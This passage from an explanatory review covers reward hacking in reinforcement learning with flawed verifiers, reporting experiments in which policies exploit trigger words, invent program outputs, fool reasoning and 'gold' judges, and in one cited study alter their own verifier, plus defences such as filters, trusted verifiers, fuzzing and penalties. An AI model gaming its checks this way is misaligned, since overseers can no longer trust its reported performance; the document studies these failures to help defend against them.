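Most filters leave some flaws behind. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* studied how much damage different flaws do by making the verifier in its arithmetic experiments accept certain wrong answers. One rule accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly", another accepted any that contained "python", and a third accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems on the first attempt.

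| What the verifier wrongly accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Outputs with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Outputs with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, both models solved roughly 20% of the problems, so the first two flaws limited learning, while the third destroyed abilities the models already had. A policy that writes "Certainly" can follow it with an ordinary solution. Once it writes "Certainly" every time, the verifier accepts every answer, all advantages are zero, and accuracy stops changing. With "python", the policies learned to write something resembling a program and then invent its output. Training reinforced this way of answering, which was nearly always wrong.

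The researchers measured this link between a trigger and correct work as the average advantage that outputs with the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They call it the *conditional advantage*. They then trained OLMo once for each of 51 three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
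| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers that tend to accompany correct work led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare at first. Triggers that tend to accompany wrong answers led to collapse if they were common, but faded harmlessly if they were rare. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

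Exposure alone would not have predicted the result for "let me verify". At the start, about 15 of the 256 outputs in each step contained the phrase, and the verifier accepted all of them. This is roughly eight times the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. But the phrase is only a small part of a long solution, while their patterns made up the whole output. The arithmetic policies could also soon earn rewards by answering correctly.

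A trigger has no effect if the policy never writes it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose as if the verifier had no flaw.

Removing part of a flaw can make training worse. When the researchers' verifier accepted near-misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer false acceptances at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policies ended up less accurate. One-sided errors probably push the policy to guess consistently too high or too low, whereas errors on both sides roughly cancel. A filter that blocks only half of a flaw could have the same effect.

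The paper also combined a flaw with what was in effect a filter. It took a verifier that accepts "Certainly" and added the rule that rejects correct answers in English. The rule was aimed at something other than the exploit, but outputs that met both conditions were rejected. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly", and learned almost normally after a delay. OLMo collapsed completely, a far worse outcome than without the rule.

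### What a trusted verifier adds

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also tested whether occasionally using a perfect verifier could repair training. Using it on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but training still collapsed with the "python" flaw, only slightly more slowly. Using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented that collapse.

In most cases, the policies learned to solve the problems accurately but kept writing the trigger too. The flawed verifier then accepts every output, so the policy learns only from the trusted steps. This explains why training is slower but still reaches a good result.

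Perfect verification on half of all steps is expensive, and many tasks have no perfect verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes correcting the update with trusted labels for only some of the outputs. The correction reduced hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, where the learner makes one choice per situation, but these problems are much simpler than language model training.

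The trusted check also has to be hard for the policy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies hacked judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write outputs that fooled both those judges and the "gold" judge used to measure the outputs' true quality.

### When does a block last?

Blocking one exploit gives lasting protection only if the policy cannot reach another harmful flaw. Developers can look for such flaws before training by *fuzzing* the verifier, which means testing it with many varied inputs to expose mistakes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses fuzzing to look for problems such as a code verifier that runs only the visible tests or treats printed text as proof of a correct solution.

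Lyu and colleagues point out that fuzzing doesn't measure how often the policy would produce each flaw. Combining fuzzing results with that frequency can rule out some risks. A newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other 12 patterns. Its highest exposure would have been below 0.17, so they didn't train a policy against it. But this check covers only the patterns they knew about.

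*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) argues that targeted fixes may be impractical because exploits can emerge during training and stay hard to detect. In its coding experiments, a stronger KL penalty suppressed hacking without targeting any particular exploit, but it also prevented most of the learning, leaving accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. A penalty on outputs that the starting model's default persona would rarely write also suppressed hacking, but kept the gains in accuracy.

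Honest work also has to earn enough reward, because GRPO reinforces an exploit only if the exploit passes more often than the policy's typical output. Suppose a judge always accepts a hack, and a filter catches a random 80% of its instances. The hack then passes 20% of the time, so it spreads only while the policy's typical output passes less often. On easy problems the hack would soon disappear, but on very hard ones it could still take over.

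The experiments fit this account. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time instead of always, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Li and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter policy with the original Qwen3-30B judge. It solved more problems than the small policy, and 85% of its accepted outputs were correct, compared with about half of the small policy's. None of its three runs collapsed, although the judge still wrongly accepted between 96 and 191 outputs in each.

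The filter also has to keep up with the policy. In three of the two-pattern runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. A developer who updated the filter only after confirming each exploit would often have been too late. Updating the filter on the policy's high-scoring outputs would help catch new exploits early.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies this idea to the reward model, training it to give low scores to outputs that a policy selects for their high scores. According to the paper, too much pessimism undervalues good outputs, so the policy learns to avoid them. Similarly, if developers keep tightening a filter against the policy's highest-scoring outputs, it could wrongly reject more and more good ones. Trusted labels for a sample of those outputs would help developers distinguish false rejections from false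 acceptances.

### When a delay is enough

Even a temporary block is useful if training ends before the policy finds another exploit. In the run by Huang and colleagues, hacking began at about step 450, so a developer who stopped at step 400 would have avoided it. In the blocked-pattern runs by Lyu and colleagues, a delay of 10 or 20 steps helped little in a 300-step run.

The time a policy takes to find an exploit varies widely. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers added eight biases to judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 logic problems and found that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never listed answers instead of giving a rule. Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, did so on 13 problems.

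Stopping training in time requires a trusted score, because the training reward keeps rising when hacking begins. Hacking can also disappear for a while before it succeeds. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could alter their own verifier. Their first attempts at hacking failed, and they returned to ordinary solutions before later hacking successfully. This happened most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce. Delaying hacking helps less at a company like Cursor, which keeps training its model on live use, because training has no planned end and the policy has more time to find the next exploit.
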